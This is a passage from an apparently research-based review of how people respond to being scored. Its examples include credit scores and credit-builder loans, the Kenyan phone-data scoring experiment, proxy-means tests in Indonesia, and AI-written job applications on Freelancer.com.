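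At Dartmouth and in the College Board's study, applicants with the same scores withheld them at similar rates across backgrounds. The EDU Ledger's *Test-Optional Policies Failed to Boost Underrepresented Student Applications to Elite Colleges* reports that students whose parents had not been to college submitted scores less often than others with similar high school grades. Both findings can be true if these students had lower test scores than others with the same grades. Although withholding rates were similar at Dartmouth, disadvantaged applicants lost more by withholding a good score.

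Other disadvantaged students benefited. Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025), in *Test-Optional College Admissions*, found that elite colleges enrolled more students with low scores and high grades, particularly those who came from lower-income families or whose parents had not been to college. But underrepresented students did not become more likely to apply to these colleges.

Dartmouth restored its test-score requirement for students due to graduate in 2029, partly because applicants had withheld scores. By March 2025, eight of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges had announced that they would require scores again, although most American colleges remained test-optional. A requirement stops applicants from hiding a low score, but it also gives them more reason to prepare for the test and retake it.

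Better-off students do more test preparation and retake the SAT more often, as Hu and colleagues suggested, but this explains only a small part of their advantage on the test. Goodman and colleagues found a gap in superscores between high-income and low-income students equivalent to about 167 points on a 1600-point scale. If every high-income student had a private tutor who added 37 points, and no low-income student had one, tutoring would account for little more than a fifth of that gap. The real share must be much smaller if tutoring is still anywhere near as rare as it was in 1992. If both groups retook the test at the same rate, the gap would shrink by about 9 percent.

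## Do credit scores lead people to seek credit?

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's second example was a borrower who applies for more credit to look creditworthy. *Credit Score Doctors* (Luojia Hu, Huang and Simonov, 2020) quotes a newspaper estimate from January 2015 that raising a score from 750 to 770 could save an American borrower $13,366 in interest on a $400,000 mortgage. But opening an account lowers many people's scores.

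### What a new account does to a score

Nearly all US lenders use scores from the company FICO, which calculates them from a person's credit report. FICO groups the data into five categories and publishes their approximate weights. The last column of the table shows what usually happens when someone opens a credit card.

| Category | Weight | Effect of opening a card |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | None at first. Later, paying on time helps and paying late hurts |
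| Amounts owed | 30% | Raises the score if the person now uses a smaller share of their available credit |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Lowers the score, because the average account is now younger |
| New credit | 10% | Lowers the score, because the report shows an inquiry from the lender and a new account |
| Credit mix | 10% | May raise the score if the person had only other kinds of loan |

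Suppose someone owes $900 on their only card, which is six years old and has a limit of $1,000. They are using 90 percent of their available credit, a share that lenders call the utilisation rate. A second card with a limit of $2,000 cuts it to 30 percent:

$$\frac{900}{1{,}000} = 90\%, \qquad \frac{900}{1{,}000 + 2{,}000} = 30\%$$

Opening the new card also lowers the average age of the person's accounts from six years to three and adds an inquiry to the credit report. The old card is still at 90 percent of its limit, but moving $600 of the debt to the new card would put both at 30 percent. Repaying $600 would also lower the overall rate to 30 percent, without a second card, and leave the person with only $300 of debt.

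The new card does much less for someone who owes $900 on a limit of $30,000. Their rate falls from 3 to 2.8 percent, while the inquiry and the younger account still count against them. The person at 90 percent has the most to gain, but a cautious lender might refuse them the card or offer a limit of $300, which would lower their rate only to 69 percent.

FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* reports that people with high scores tend to apply for new credit only when they need it. Someone who imitated them would open fewer accounts. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's example therefore fits some borrowers much better than others, and it best fits people who have no score. CFPB's *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020) estimates that about 26 million American adults have no credit record and another 19 million have records too thin or too old to score. Most of these people would have to borrow before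 a lender could score them.

### Loans that exist to create a record

The most direct evidence that some people borrow in order to be scored is the credit-builder loan, which some lenders sell for this purpose. The borrower gets no money at the start. The lender puts its own money into a locked account and gradually releases it as the borrower makes monthly payments, which the lender reports to the credit bureaus. Such a loan is no help with a bill that is due now, so people who open one must want a better credit record, a way to save, or both.

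In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2019) tested whether a credit-builder loan works. The CFPB funded the research and published a summary. The loan was for $600 over twelve months. Borrowers paid about $54 a month, and the credit union immediately returned $50 of it, so a year of good payment history cost them about $48.

The researchers approached customers at branches of a credit union in the Midwest and enrolled 1,531 who said they were interested in building their credit. One randomly chosen group could open the loan immediately, while the others first had to complete up to an hour of online lessons. In the first group 30 percent opened the loan, compared with 12 percent in the second. Most people in the first group therefore didn't take the loan, even though they wanted better credit and could open it immediately.

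On average, the loan had almost no effect on scores, because it helped people without existing debt and harmed people with it.

| Outcome | No existing debt | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|
| Had a score at the start | 40% | 98% |
| Effect of immediate access on the score | +8.9 points | −3.1 points |
| Borrowers who paid the credit-builder loan late at least once | 45% | 36% |
| Effect on late payments on other loans | No evidence of any | More late payments among those with instalment loans |

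About one person in five opened the loan because of the easier access, so the 12-point difference between the two columns corresponds to a difference of about 60 points among those people. For people without debt, the loan also raised the chance of having a score by about a quarter.

The fee was small, but borrowers needed $54 in hand every month, even though they would get most of it back almost immediately. Nearly two thirds of participants had less than that in their credit union accounts when they signed up. The same loan at the same price was easy for some people to manage but made others fall behind on debts they already had, which is the kind of unequal burden that Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan had in mind.

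However, the loans did not make credit scores any worse at predicting who would repay. Borrowers could improve their records only by paying on time, and those who didn't lowered their scores. Burke and colleagues conclude that the loan reveals useful information to lenders. This is closer to Spence's account of education, in which a costly step shows what a person was already like, than to the models in which every response is gaming.

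### Home buyers who move up a range

People who want a mortgage have a strong reason to raise their scores quickly, because many American lenders set terms by score range. The best-known cut-off is 620. Guidelines from the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised against lending to people who scored below it.

Hu, Huang and Simonov used credit-bureau records of people who bought their first home between 2000 and 2012. They divided scores into three ranges and identified buyers who had moved up a range during the year before the purchase. People were more likely to buy just after moving up. Those buyers then repaid less well than buyers who had been in the same range all year. If they had moved up by becoming more reliable, the two groups should have repaid about equally well. The table shows the share of each group who fell at least 90 days behind on some account, or worse, within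 four years.

| Range at purchase | Already in that range a year earlier | Moved up during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 550–619 | 48.7% | 58.0% |
| 620–679 | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| 680–739 | 9.7% | 16.3% |

Some of this difference is unrelated to strategy, because people who have just moved up are probably near the bottom of their new range, and a score that has risen by luck tends to fall back. Hu, Huang and Simonov controlled for the exact score and the size of the recent rise, and still found that moving up a range was associated with more missed payments.

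The study also compared ways of raising a score. A buyer can lower utilisation by reducing balances or by getting higher limits, and can pay off a loan from savings or with another loan. In cities where house prices had grown fastest, buyers were more likely than elsewhere to use the cosmetic methods (higher limits and new loans) and less likely to use the prudent ones. The gap in missed payments was also larger there, about 1.9 percentage points, against 1.05 in the cities with the slowest growth. Buyers in a booming market have more to gain from a quick improvement, which supports the strategic explanation. But estate agents and lenders also have more to gain, and may have suggested these methods.

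One of the three researchers, newly arrived in the United States with a minimal credit score, had followed an estate agent's suggestion to borrow against an old car. A loan officer at the bank helped to arrange three one-month loans of $5,000 each, which raised the score by more than 140 points, to 745. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan describe this behaviour, but it doesn't seem to have been typical of the buyers. At least three quarters of them had no new personal loan on record in the year before they bought, although quarterly records could miss a one-month loan.

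Hu, Huang and Simonov don't take a firm position on whether buyers raised their scores deliberately or waited for a lucky rise and then bought. They think waiting is less likely, because people could not easily monitor their scores for most of the period. But this also made it harder to raise a score deliberately, unless someone with access to the score was advising the buyer. The researchers also found no sign that people were aiming precisely at the cut-offs. If they had been, most would have stopped just above a cut-off, but larger rises in score were more strongly linked to buying.

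Whatever the buyers intended, reliable borrowers covered part of the losses on those who had only just moved into a higher score range, because lenders charged everyone in a range similar rates. Hu, Huang and Simonov roughly estimate this cost at $7,100 to $11,200 over the life of a $100,000 mortgage.

### Renting someone else's history

People can also improve a credit record without borrowing. Parents, for example, add their children to an old card as authorised users, which *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007) describes as a common strategy. An authorised user doesn't have to pay the bill, but the account's whole history appears on their report. In 2007 companies began to sell the same advantage to strangers, a practice that became known as piggybacking. For a fee, they found a cardholder willing to add the customer, who never received the card or the account number.

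Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much a customer could gain. They added an imaginary account to each of 232,467 people's credit records from 2003. The account was opened in 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They then recalculated the scores with a model built by Federal Reserve staff. The model ranks people from 0 to 100, so its points are percentiles, not FICO points.

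The average gain was 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from a starting average of 37.9. More than a quarter of people with subprime scores, the lowest category, moved up to the next one. Piggybacking helped people with a bad record far less. Only 7.9 percent of subprime borrowers with two or more recent missed payments moved up to the next category. These figures are close to the maximum possible gain because the researchers chose an unusually good account. They did not measure how many people had paid for piggybacking, and doubted that anyone could identify them from credit records.

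The people with the most to gain were often the least likely to be on someone else's account already. About 20 percent of Black people in the sample were authorised users, compared with 40 percent of white people, but Black people would have gained 7.5 points from the imaginary account, compared with 5.5 for white people. The pattern was similar for people under 30. Being added to a relative's account for free therefore tends to help people who need it less. A commercial service could in principle narrow this difference for those able to pay the fee.

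Scoring companies could not simply delete authorised-user accounts from every lender's calculations. A federal rule from the 1970s requires lenders to consider a spouse's card account if the applicant is an authorised user on it, because married women had struggled to get credit when their histories were in their husbands' names. Lenders' reports to the bureaus generally don't show which authorised users are spouses. FICO responded to piggybacking by giving all authorised-user accounts less weight, while VantageScore, a rival scoring model, left them out.

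Avery, Brevoort and Canner tested how leaving out authorised-user accounts would affect the Federal Reserve model. Its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 57.1 to 57.0 on a common measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones. Scores would also barely change for authorised users with several accounts of their own. But those with no more than two accounts of their own would lose about 5 points on average, and for people with so little history the authorised-user accounts had carried useful information. Removing a feature because some people game it also removes it for people who acquired it honestly.

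### Showing people their scores

The studies of home buyers and piggybacking can't show how people would have behaved if nobody had drawn their attention to a score. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) came closer to showing this, with a field experiment on 406,994 people who had student loans from Sallie Mae. In June 2015 Sallie Mae began to show customers their FICO scores on its website, along with two reasons for the score, such as a short credit history. It chose about 90 percent of the borrowers at random and emailed them every quarter to tell them that a score was available. The rest could also see their scores but got no emails.

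Over the first year, the emails raised the share of people who looked at their scores by 8 percentage points. At the end of that year, 17.5 percent of borrowers who did not receive the emails had recently been at least 30 days late on some account. Among those who did receive them, this share was 0.7 percentage points lower and the average credit score was 0.7 points higher. These effects are small because most people ignored the emails. If the effects came entirely from the extra people who looked at their scores, looking cut late payment by 9 percentage points and raised scores by 8.2 points. The improvement in late payment was greatest among people who started with scores from 600 to 638, and had faded by the end of the second year.

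The effect on opening accounts was much weaker. The share of people with at least one credit card or similar account rose by 0.3 percentage points, from a base of 76 percent. Homonoff and colleagues' 2018 draft listed this among its main results, but in the 2019 version the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Even if real, the effect amounts to three more account holders for every thousand people emailed. Some of them may have applied because they learned from their score that a lender would accept them, rather than to raise it.

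People responded mainly by paying on time, which is very nearly what lenders want to predict. In Homonoff and colleagues' survey of 3,511 of the borrowers, those who had received emails were less likely to overestimate their own scores but no better at identifying actions that improve a score. Seeing a lower score than they expected may have made them more careful without teaching them new ways to raise it. The average borrower was 25, and few people that age are about to apply for a mortgage, so the experiment may have missed the group with the most reason to game a score.

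The experiment also measured the effect of drawing attention to a score, whereas Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's claim is about the effect of being scored. Lenders could use FICO scores to judge people in both groups, so the experiment could not measure that effect. Causal evidence that credit scoring leads people to seek credit is therefore limited. A direct test would need a scoring company to change how it treats new accounts for some people but not others.

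### Lenders who stopped looking further

Lenders also change their behaviour when a score becomes important. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. The investors could see a borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer had learned in an interview, such as whether the borrower was likely to lose their job. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to gather such information. These two measures explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006.

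A model's predictions can become wrong when a lender stops interviewing applicants. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score. Eighty have secure jobs and a 10 percent chance of default, and twenty have insecure jobs and a 50 percent chance. A lender that interviews everyone lends only to the eighty with secure jobs, so its records show a 10 percent default rate for that score. If the lender then stops interviewing and lends to all 100, eight of those with secure jobs and ten of those with insecure jobs will default, a rate of 18 percent. A model built on the old records will still predict 10 percent, even though no applicant has done anything to change their score.

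Rajan and colleagues found this pattern in real loans. They built a model of default from mortgages issued between 1997 and 2000 and applied it to later ones. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as lenders sold a larger share of their loans. The error was largest for borrowers with low scores and large loans relative to the value of the house, for whom an interview would have been most useful. It was smaller where borrowers had fully documented their jobs and incomes. Falling house prices also caused defaults in the later years, but about half of the error remained when the researchers allowed for falling prices and kept updating the model.

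They call this a case of the Lucas critique, since the model relied on a relationship that depended on how lenders behaved. In the 2015 published version, they add that lenders had an incentive to issue loans that looked good on the reported measures even when other information suggested a worse borrower. Espeland and Sauder's law schools did much the same when they chose students for their test scores. Borrowers who boosted their own scores could also have added to the error. Hu, Huang and Simonov found larger gaps in missed payments among buyers with scores of 620 or more in 2004–2007 than in the years before or after. But score-boosting alone would not easily explain why full documentation helped.

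### New data in the scores

Hu, Huang and Simonov recommended that lenders look at how a score has changed over time as well as its latest value. A newer FICO model, 10T, uses data from the past 24 months, according to the home-buying company Opendoor. It may give a higher score to someone who has steadily paid down debt and a lower one to someone whose balances have been rising. A borrower who arranges a higher credit limit the month before applying for a mortgage would presumably gain less than under the older models.

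Opendoor also reports that VantageScore 4.0 can use rent and utility payments and score about 37 million more people than older models. Tenants whose landlords report their rent could get a score without borrowing, which would remove their strongest reason to seek credit. The instalment lender Affirm has started using a model that approves some people who have no FICO score, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026).

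Credit scores are also starting to include "buy now, pay later" loans, which are Affirm's business. Morga (2026) reports in *Americans are using buy now, pay later more than ever* that Americans spent more than $160 billion through such plans in 2025, about half of it through plans with four payments over six weeks. These loans used to have no effect on credit scores, but that has changed, according to the Seattle DJC (2026). But Blankenship (2026), in *Could You Have More Debt Than Your Credit Report Shows?*, cites the Federal Reserve as saying that most four-payment loans still don't appear on credit reports.

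If more small instalment loans appear on credit reports, some people may take them out to build a record, and others may avoid them for fear of looking overstretched. Researchers will find it hard to tell from the accounts alone why someone borrowed. The borrowers Morga interviewed were using the loans to buy groceries they could not otherwise afford, but on a credit report their repeated borrowing could look just like an attempt to build a score.

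## How strongly do people respond to being scored by an algorithm?

Researchers can separate people's responses to a score from their other reasons for acting by setting the rewards themselves and assigning offers at random. Björkegren and colleagues did this in Kenya with a phone app. They know of no earlier study that used real people to test a scoring rule designed to anticipate how people respond to it.

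### Paying people to use their phones differently

Digital lenders in Kenya use phone data to decide who gets a loan. At the time of the experiment, about 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have good reason to learn which phone habits affect the decision. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers and the Busara Center in Nairobi built an app that imitated the lenders' apps, and recruited 1,557 adult smartphone owners. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, such as how many calls they made and when they sent texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

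In the first stage, participants had nothing to do in some weeks, and in others the app offered them a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour. One offer was 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers used the resulting changes to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. In their model, changing a behaviour by $d$ units a week has a manipulation cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, so a person rewarded $\beta$ per unit changes it by $\beta/c$. The table gives the estimated $c$ for several behaviours and the weekly change it implies for a reward of one cent per unit.

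| Behaviour | $c$ (in cents) | Extra units a week |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Each different person who sends a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were easy to change, calls were harder, and anything that depended on several other people was harder still. Complex measures, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. But some of the best predictors were also easy to change, including the phone's average battery level.

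The evidence that people responded to the rewards is much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate. In a direct comparison of weeks, for example, a reward of one cent per text raised the number of texts by about 25 a week, with a standard error of 16. Rewarding one behaviour could also change another. People who earned money for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring.

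Participants differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, and people who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9 percent easier than others. These differences limit how well a designer can correct for gaming, but they were much smaller than in the researchers' simulation of retraining.

Guesses were a poor substitute for the experiment in estimating how hard each behaviour is to change. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and Busara staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards for different behaviours. The correlation between the difficulty implied by their answers and that measured in the experiment was only 0.30.

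### From single behaviours to whole scoring rules

In the second stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Other offers rewarded people for using their phones like someone intelligent or someone with advanced technical skills. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either an ordinary rule or one designed to account for people's responses. They also randomly chose whether participants learned only the goal or saw the whole formula, with a calculator for trying out different amounts of each behaviour.

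No rule used more than three behaviours, so that people could follow it on a small screen. The two rules for income, in cents, were

$$\text{ordinary} = 301 + 0.625\,C - 0.395\,S + 0.065\,R$$

$$\text{response-aware} = 305 + 0.542\,C - 0.107\,S - 0.121\,E$$

where $C$ is calls made, $S$ texts sent, $R$ texts received and $E$ evening texts. The response-aware rule cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters, because people could change their texting so easily, but cut the weight on calls by only 13 percent.

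The next table shows the typical error of each type of rule, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to guess. The error is the root mean squared difference between what people were paid under the rule and what the researchers wanted to pay them, given their real characteristics.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Response-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
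| Reward, with the formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, with the formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent. Replacing the hidden ordinary rule with a disclosed response-aware rule raised the error by only 9.3 percent. Disclosing the response-aware rule raised its own error by about 11 percent, about half the increase for the ordinary rule.

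The researchers' model predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary rule's error to $7.78, but it reached only $4.64. For the response-aware rule, the predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. The method therefore picked the better rule but overestimated the other rule's error, presumably because participants did not exploit the formula as thoroughly as the model assumed.

The phone data were also weak predictors, explaining only about 3 percent of the differences in income between participants ($R^2 \approx 0.03$) and about as much of the differences in intelligence-test results. The typical error of a rule this weak is only 1 or 2 percent lower than the error from paying everyone the same average amount. Disclosing the ordinary income rule raised its error by about 3.5 percent, which would eliminate that advantage. But each group had fewer than a hundred observations,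 so this increase could easily be chance. The difference between the two disclosed income rules was not statistically significant either. The benefit of anticipating people's responses is clear only in the average over all characteristics.

That average may overstate the method's benefit. Björkegren and colleagues explain in the online appendix that they chose characteristics partly because the ordinary and response-aware rules for them differed enough to compare. They acknowledge that this tends to favour characteristics whose rules are more sensitive to manipulation. A lender would probably gain less from anticipating responses on a prediction problem chosen at random.

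### People respond to the rule they imagine

Participants who could not see the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Across all the formulas, 61 percent of the estimated effects were in the opposite direction to the one rewarded, and 21 percent were in the opposite direction and statistically significant. When participants could see the formula, 75 percent of the effects were in the rewarded direction.

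The ordinary income rule, for example, rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. People who knew only that the app was looking for high earners made about 5 fewer calls a week and sent about 12 more texts. People who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts. The estimates for this rule are too imprecise to exclude chance, but they follow the general pattern. Perhaps some participants assumed that high earners send a lot of texts. Hiding the formula protected the rule's accuracy fairly well, but people who tried to earn more could lose money if they guessed the formula wrongly.

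People may also change their behaviour simply because an algorithm is scoring them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran twelve studies with 13,342 people. They asked most participants to apply for a real or imaginary place and told them that either an AI or a human would assess them. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human. The table gives results from five of the studies. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, and *r* measures how strongly the type of assessor is related to the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1.

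| Study | People | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers rating themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | *d* = 0.25 |
| Imaginary college application, analytical approach from 1 to 7 | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | *d* = 0.44 |
| Imaginary job application, representative US sample, lower is more analytical | 1,166 | 2.54 | 3.00 | *d* = 0.30 |
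| Two-stage study, analytical approach from 1 to 7 | 1,138 | 5.85 | 5.60 | *d* = 0.26 |
| Ranking of eight attributes, lower is more analytical | 1,789 | 16 | 18 | *r* = 0.11 |

In the two-stage study, people who described themselves without any assessor in mind averaged 5.42, so people exaggerated a little for a human and more than twice as much for an AI. At least four days later, everyone answered again with a randomly chosen assessor. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some of them would probably have crossed the threshold anyway, because people rarely answer the same questions the same way twice.

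The freelancer pilot was the closest to real hiring. The researchers posted two identical jobs for an event planner on Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human assessor, and invited 1,861 freelancers to apply for one or the other. They alternated the invitations in batches and could not guarantee random assignment. Freelancers also chose whether to apply, so the AI assessor may have attracted a different sort of person. Applicants then had to "convince" the named assessor and say whether they were analytical or intuitive, a question likely to make them think about what an AI would like.

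Most of the larger effects come from people reporting how they would approach a task they never had to do. The ranking studies are better evidence, since participants knew their answers could get them into a paid research pool and had to rank four analytical and four intuitive attributes in a single list. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if a person puts all four first and to 26 if all four come last. The median total was 16 when an algorithm assessed participants and 18 when a person did, but the effect was small in every ranking study. Even these studies measured how people described themselves, so they can't show whether applicants would also work differently.

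Participants thought that an AI cared more about analytical qualities than a human would. To test whether this belief caused the effect, the researchers tried to change it. When they asked some people to consider why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the effect disappeared. In another study, they told people that it was a mistake to think algorithms couldn't process emotions and intuition, and asked them to write down a reason why the algorithm might focus on these. This short exercise reversed the effect, although nothing about the assessment had changed. The median was 21, compared with 20 for a human assessor and 19 for an algorithm without the instruction.

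Adding a human to the process weakened the response but did not eliminate it. When participants learned that an AI would handle the first stages and a person would make the final decision, their rankings fell between those of the other two groups.

### Hiding a television and driving more safely

People may lie about a feature if changing it would be expensive. Many governments in poorer countries can't observe incomes, so they estimate them from a household's possessions and housing to decide who gets aid. If Indonesian households fully understood their government's formula, it would work like a tax of about 15 percent on their consumption. The government keeps the formula secret, but households can tell from the interviewers' questions which possessions might count.

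For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the government to vary two questions in a 2015 census of 25 million households. Interviewers asked about flat-screen televisions in randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in the others. A second random draw determined whether they asked about SIM cards or toilets.

About six months after the census, a separate national survey asked households about all four items. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 15 percent less likely to report owning one. Only about 11 percent of Indonesian households owned a flat-screen television, so the fall was less than two percentage points. Retailers' records showed no drop in sales. The researchers conclude that at least 96 percent of the fall came from changes in reporting rather than buying.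 The difference had disappeared a year later. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect at any point.

Unlike most people scored by automated systems, Indonesian households supply the data themselves. A family can cover its television when an interviewer comes, but going without one means giving up something it wants for an uncertain benefit at the next census, three or four years away. The survey that picked up the misreporting wasn't used to decide who got aid, so the misreporting also distorted the statistics that governments use to measure poverty. We can't tell from that survey how many people misled the census itself.

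Drivers have less room to lie when an insurer records how they drive. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies an American insurer that offered customers a possible discount for letting it monitor their driving. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined became about 30 percent safer while being monitored. This response is an improvement because it reduces the accident risk that the insurer wants to predict. But an insurer that assumed people would drive just as carefully after the monitoring ended might set their premiums too low.

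### Job applications written with AI

A good cover letter used to take some effort to write, so employers could treat one as a sign of a serious candidate. Generative AI has removed most of that effort. Researchers can observe the change in unusual detail on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short online jobs, because it records what applicants wrote and when they clicked.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to grade how closely applications fitted the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employers valued well-tailored applications. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with the same increase in the chance of success as a bid $26 lower, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. The median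 applicant spent only about 42 seconds reading the advertisement and applying, but when the same person spent longer, the application tended to score higher. Among the applicants employers hired, both the score and the time spent predicted a completed job with a five-star rating.

By spring 2024 the average tailoring score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and the median time spent on an application had fallen to about 26 seconds. A higher score no longer predicted a five-star result. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, more time spent now went with a lower score. Employers still gave some weight to tailoring, but they valued a one-standard-deviation increase in the score at only about $15. Applications per job had risen from 29 to 63.

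To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market, in which able workers found it easier to write good applications, much as Spence's productive workers found education easier. When they removed the written application from the model and kept everything else the same, employers hired people from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and people from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when employers could tell applicants apart only by price. Total gains to workers and employers fell by 1 percent, and employers did about as well as before because they paid lower wages. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers still found tailored applications somewhat useful in 2024.

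*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) focuses on the AI tool, which the site introduced in April 2023 for members who paid at least $8.95 a month. It compares members with and without access, using eight months of data and 5 million letters. Using the tool made letters more closely tailored to the job, by 1.36 standard deviations. It also seemed to raise the chance that an employer would contact the applicant, from 7.0 to about 10.6 percent, but this estimate is imprecise and the benefit faded after two months.

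Applicants used the tool for only 17 percent of letters, yet the correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 51 percent after its launch. Part of the fall may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Cui and colleagues' model explains how partial use can have such a large effect. Suppose weak workers write letters that score 4, strong workers write letters that score 8, and the tool adds 4 points. If everyone used it, the scores would be 8 and 12, and employers could still tell the two groups apart. If only some people use it, a score of 8 may come from a weak worker with the tool or a strong worker without it. The actual tool helped weak writers more than strong ones, so employers would learn less from the letters even if everyone used it.

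Employers relied slightly more on applicants' past reviews, and the correlation between reviews and being contacted rose by 5 percent. Reviews are harder to fake, but they favour people who already have them. In Galdin and Silbert's later sample, 84 percent of workers had applied for at least one job without ever having been hired on the site. Reviews are also a poor substitute for what employers had learned from the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

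AI may not always help weak candidates catch up. According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about research by Bo Cowgill, generative AI reduces the differences between applicants under some conditions and makes differences in skill clearer under others. Most users of the Freelancer tool submitted its draft almost unchanged, but those who had written well before tended to edit more, and people who edited more were more likely to get a job offer. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most but did not get them more interviews, because the models mainly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

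### Models of people who respond imperfectly

Most models of strategic classification can't describe a participant in Kenya who texts more to please a rule that penalises texting. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, replace the perfectly rational person in these models with one who has three biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices:

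- Loss aversion makes the cost of changing a feature feel larger than a gain of the same size.
- Reference points make people judge a result against what they expected or hoped for.
- Probability distortion makes a small chance of success feel larger than it is.

A designer who ignores these biases can make two kinds of mistake. The first, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence, is guarding against gaming that doesn't happen. The college with a cut-off of 0.8 makes this mistake if raising a score feels twice as hard to applicants as it really is. It then rejects some qualified people, just as it did when raising a score really was twice as hard as the college expected.

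The second mistake is under-defence, which happens when people change their features more than the designer expected. An applicant with a 5 percent chance of getting a place worth 1 should spend no more than 0.05 on it, but one who feels that the chance is 15 percent might spend up to 0.15.

Goodman and colleagues found that students who just missed a round-number SAT total were more likely to retake the test, which is some evidence for reference points. The evidence on loss aversion is less clear. In Kenya, some offers started with a fixed payment and deducted money for each call or text. If people were simply loss averse, they would respond more strongly to deductions than to rewards, but they responded less strongly. They may have found it harder to receive fewer calls than to make more, so the comparison doesn't isolate loss aversion.

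According to Lv and colleagues, loss aversion can also lead people to give up if they dwell on the effort, or to do more than they need to if they dwell on the fear of rejection. A designer would have to measure which response is more common among real applicants before using the theory to move a cut-off.

Ignorance of the rule may matter as much as any of these biases. In Björkegren and colleagues' main model, where people value each extra shilling equally, uncertainty about the rule doesn't change the average response as long as people's guesses are right on average. If people dislike risk, uncertainty makes them respond less. The participants who could not see the formula fit neither case, because their guesses were wrong in the same direction often enough to move average behaviour the wrong way.

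### What makes a response large or small

The following table compares the settings by what people knew and what they had to do. The effects are in different units, so they can't be ranked by size.

| Setting | What people knew about the rule | Easiest way to respond | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, formula disclosed | The exact weights | Change calls and texts for a week | The ordinary rule's error rose by 23% |
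| Kenya, formula hidden | Only the goal | Change calls and texts for a week | Most estimated effects went against the rule |
| AI assessment | That an AI was assessing them | Describe oneself differently | Small to moderate shifts towards "analytical" |
| Aid in Indonesia | The questions but not the formula | Hide a television | 15% fewer households reported one, but sales did not fall |
| Monitored driving | That the insurer was recording their driving | Drive more carefully | Drivers became about 30% safer |
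| Freelancer.com | Whatever they had learned about employers' tastes | Click a button | Tailoring's correlation with being contacted fell by 51% |

How strongly people respond depends a good deal on how easy a feature is to change. In Kenya, the same reward per unit would produce about fourteen times as many extra texts as extra calls. Indonesian households hid televisions but did not stop buying them. On Freelancer.com, people began to submit much better applications when writing them became almost effortless, although the reward for a good one had not grown. A feature that seems safe because it takes effort to fake may become unsafe when a new tool removes that effort.

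What people know about how they are scored mostly affects the direction of their response. Participants in Kenya changed their behaviour whether or not they could see the formula, but their changes usually paid only when they could see it. People who expected an AI assessor had no formula and relied on a common belief about what scores well with a computer. Such a belief can move everyone's answers in the same direction even if it is false.

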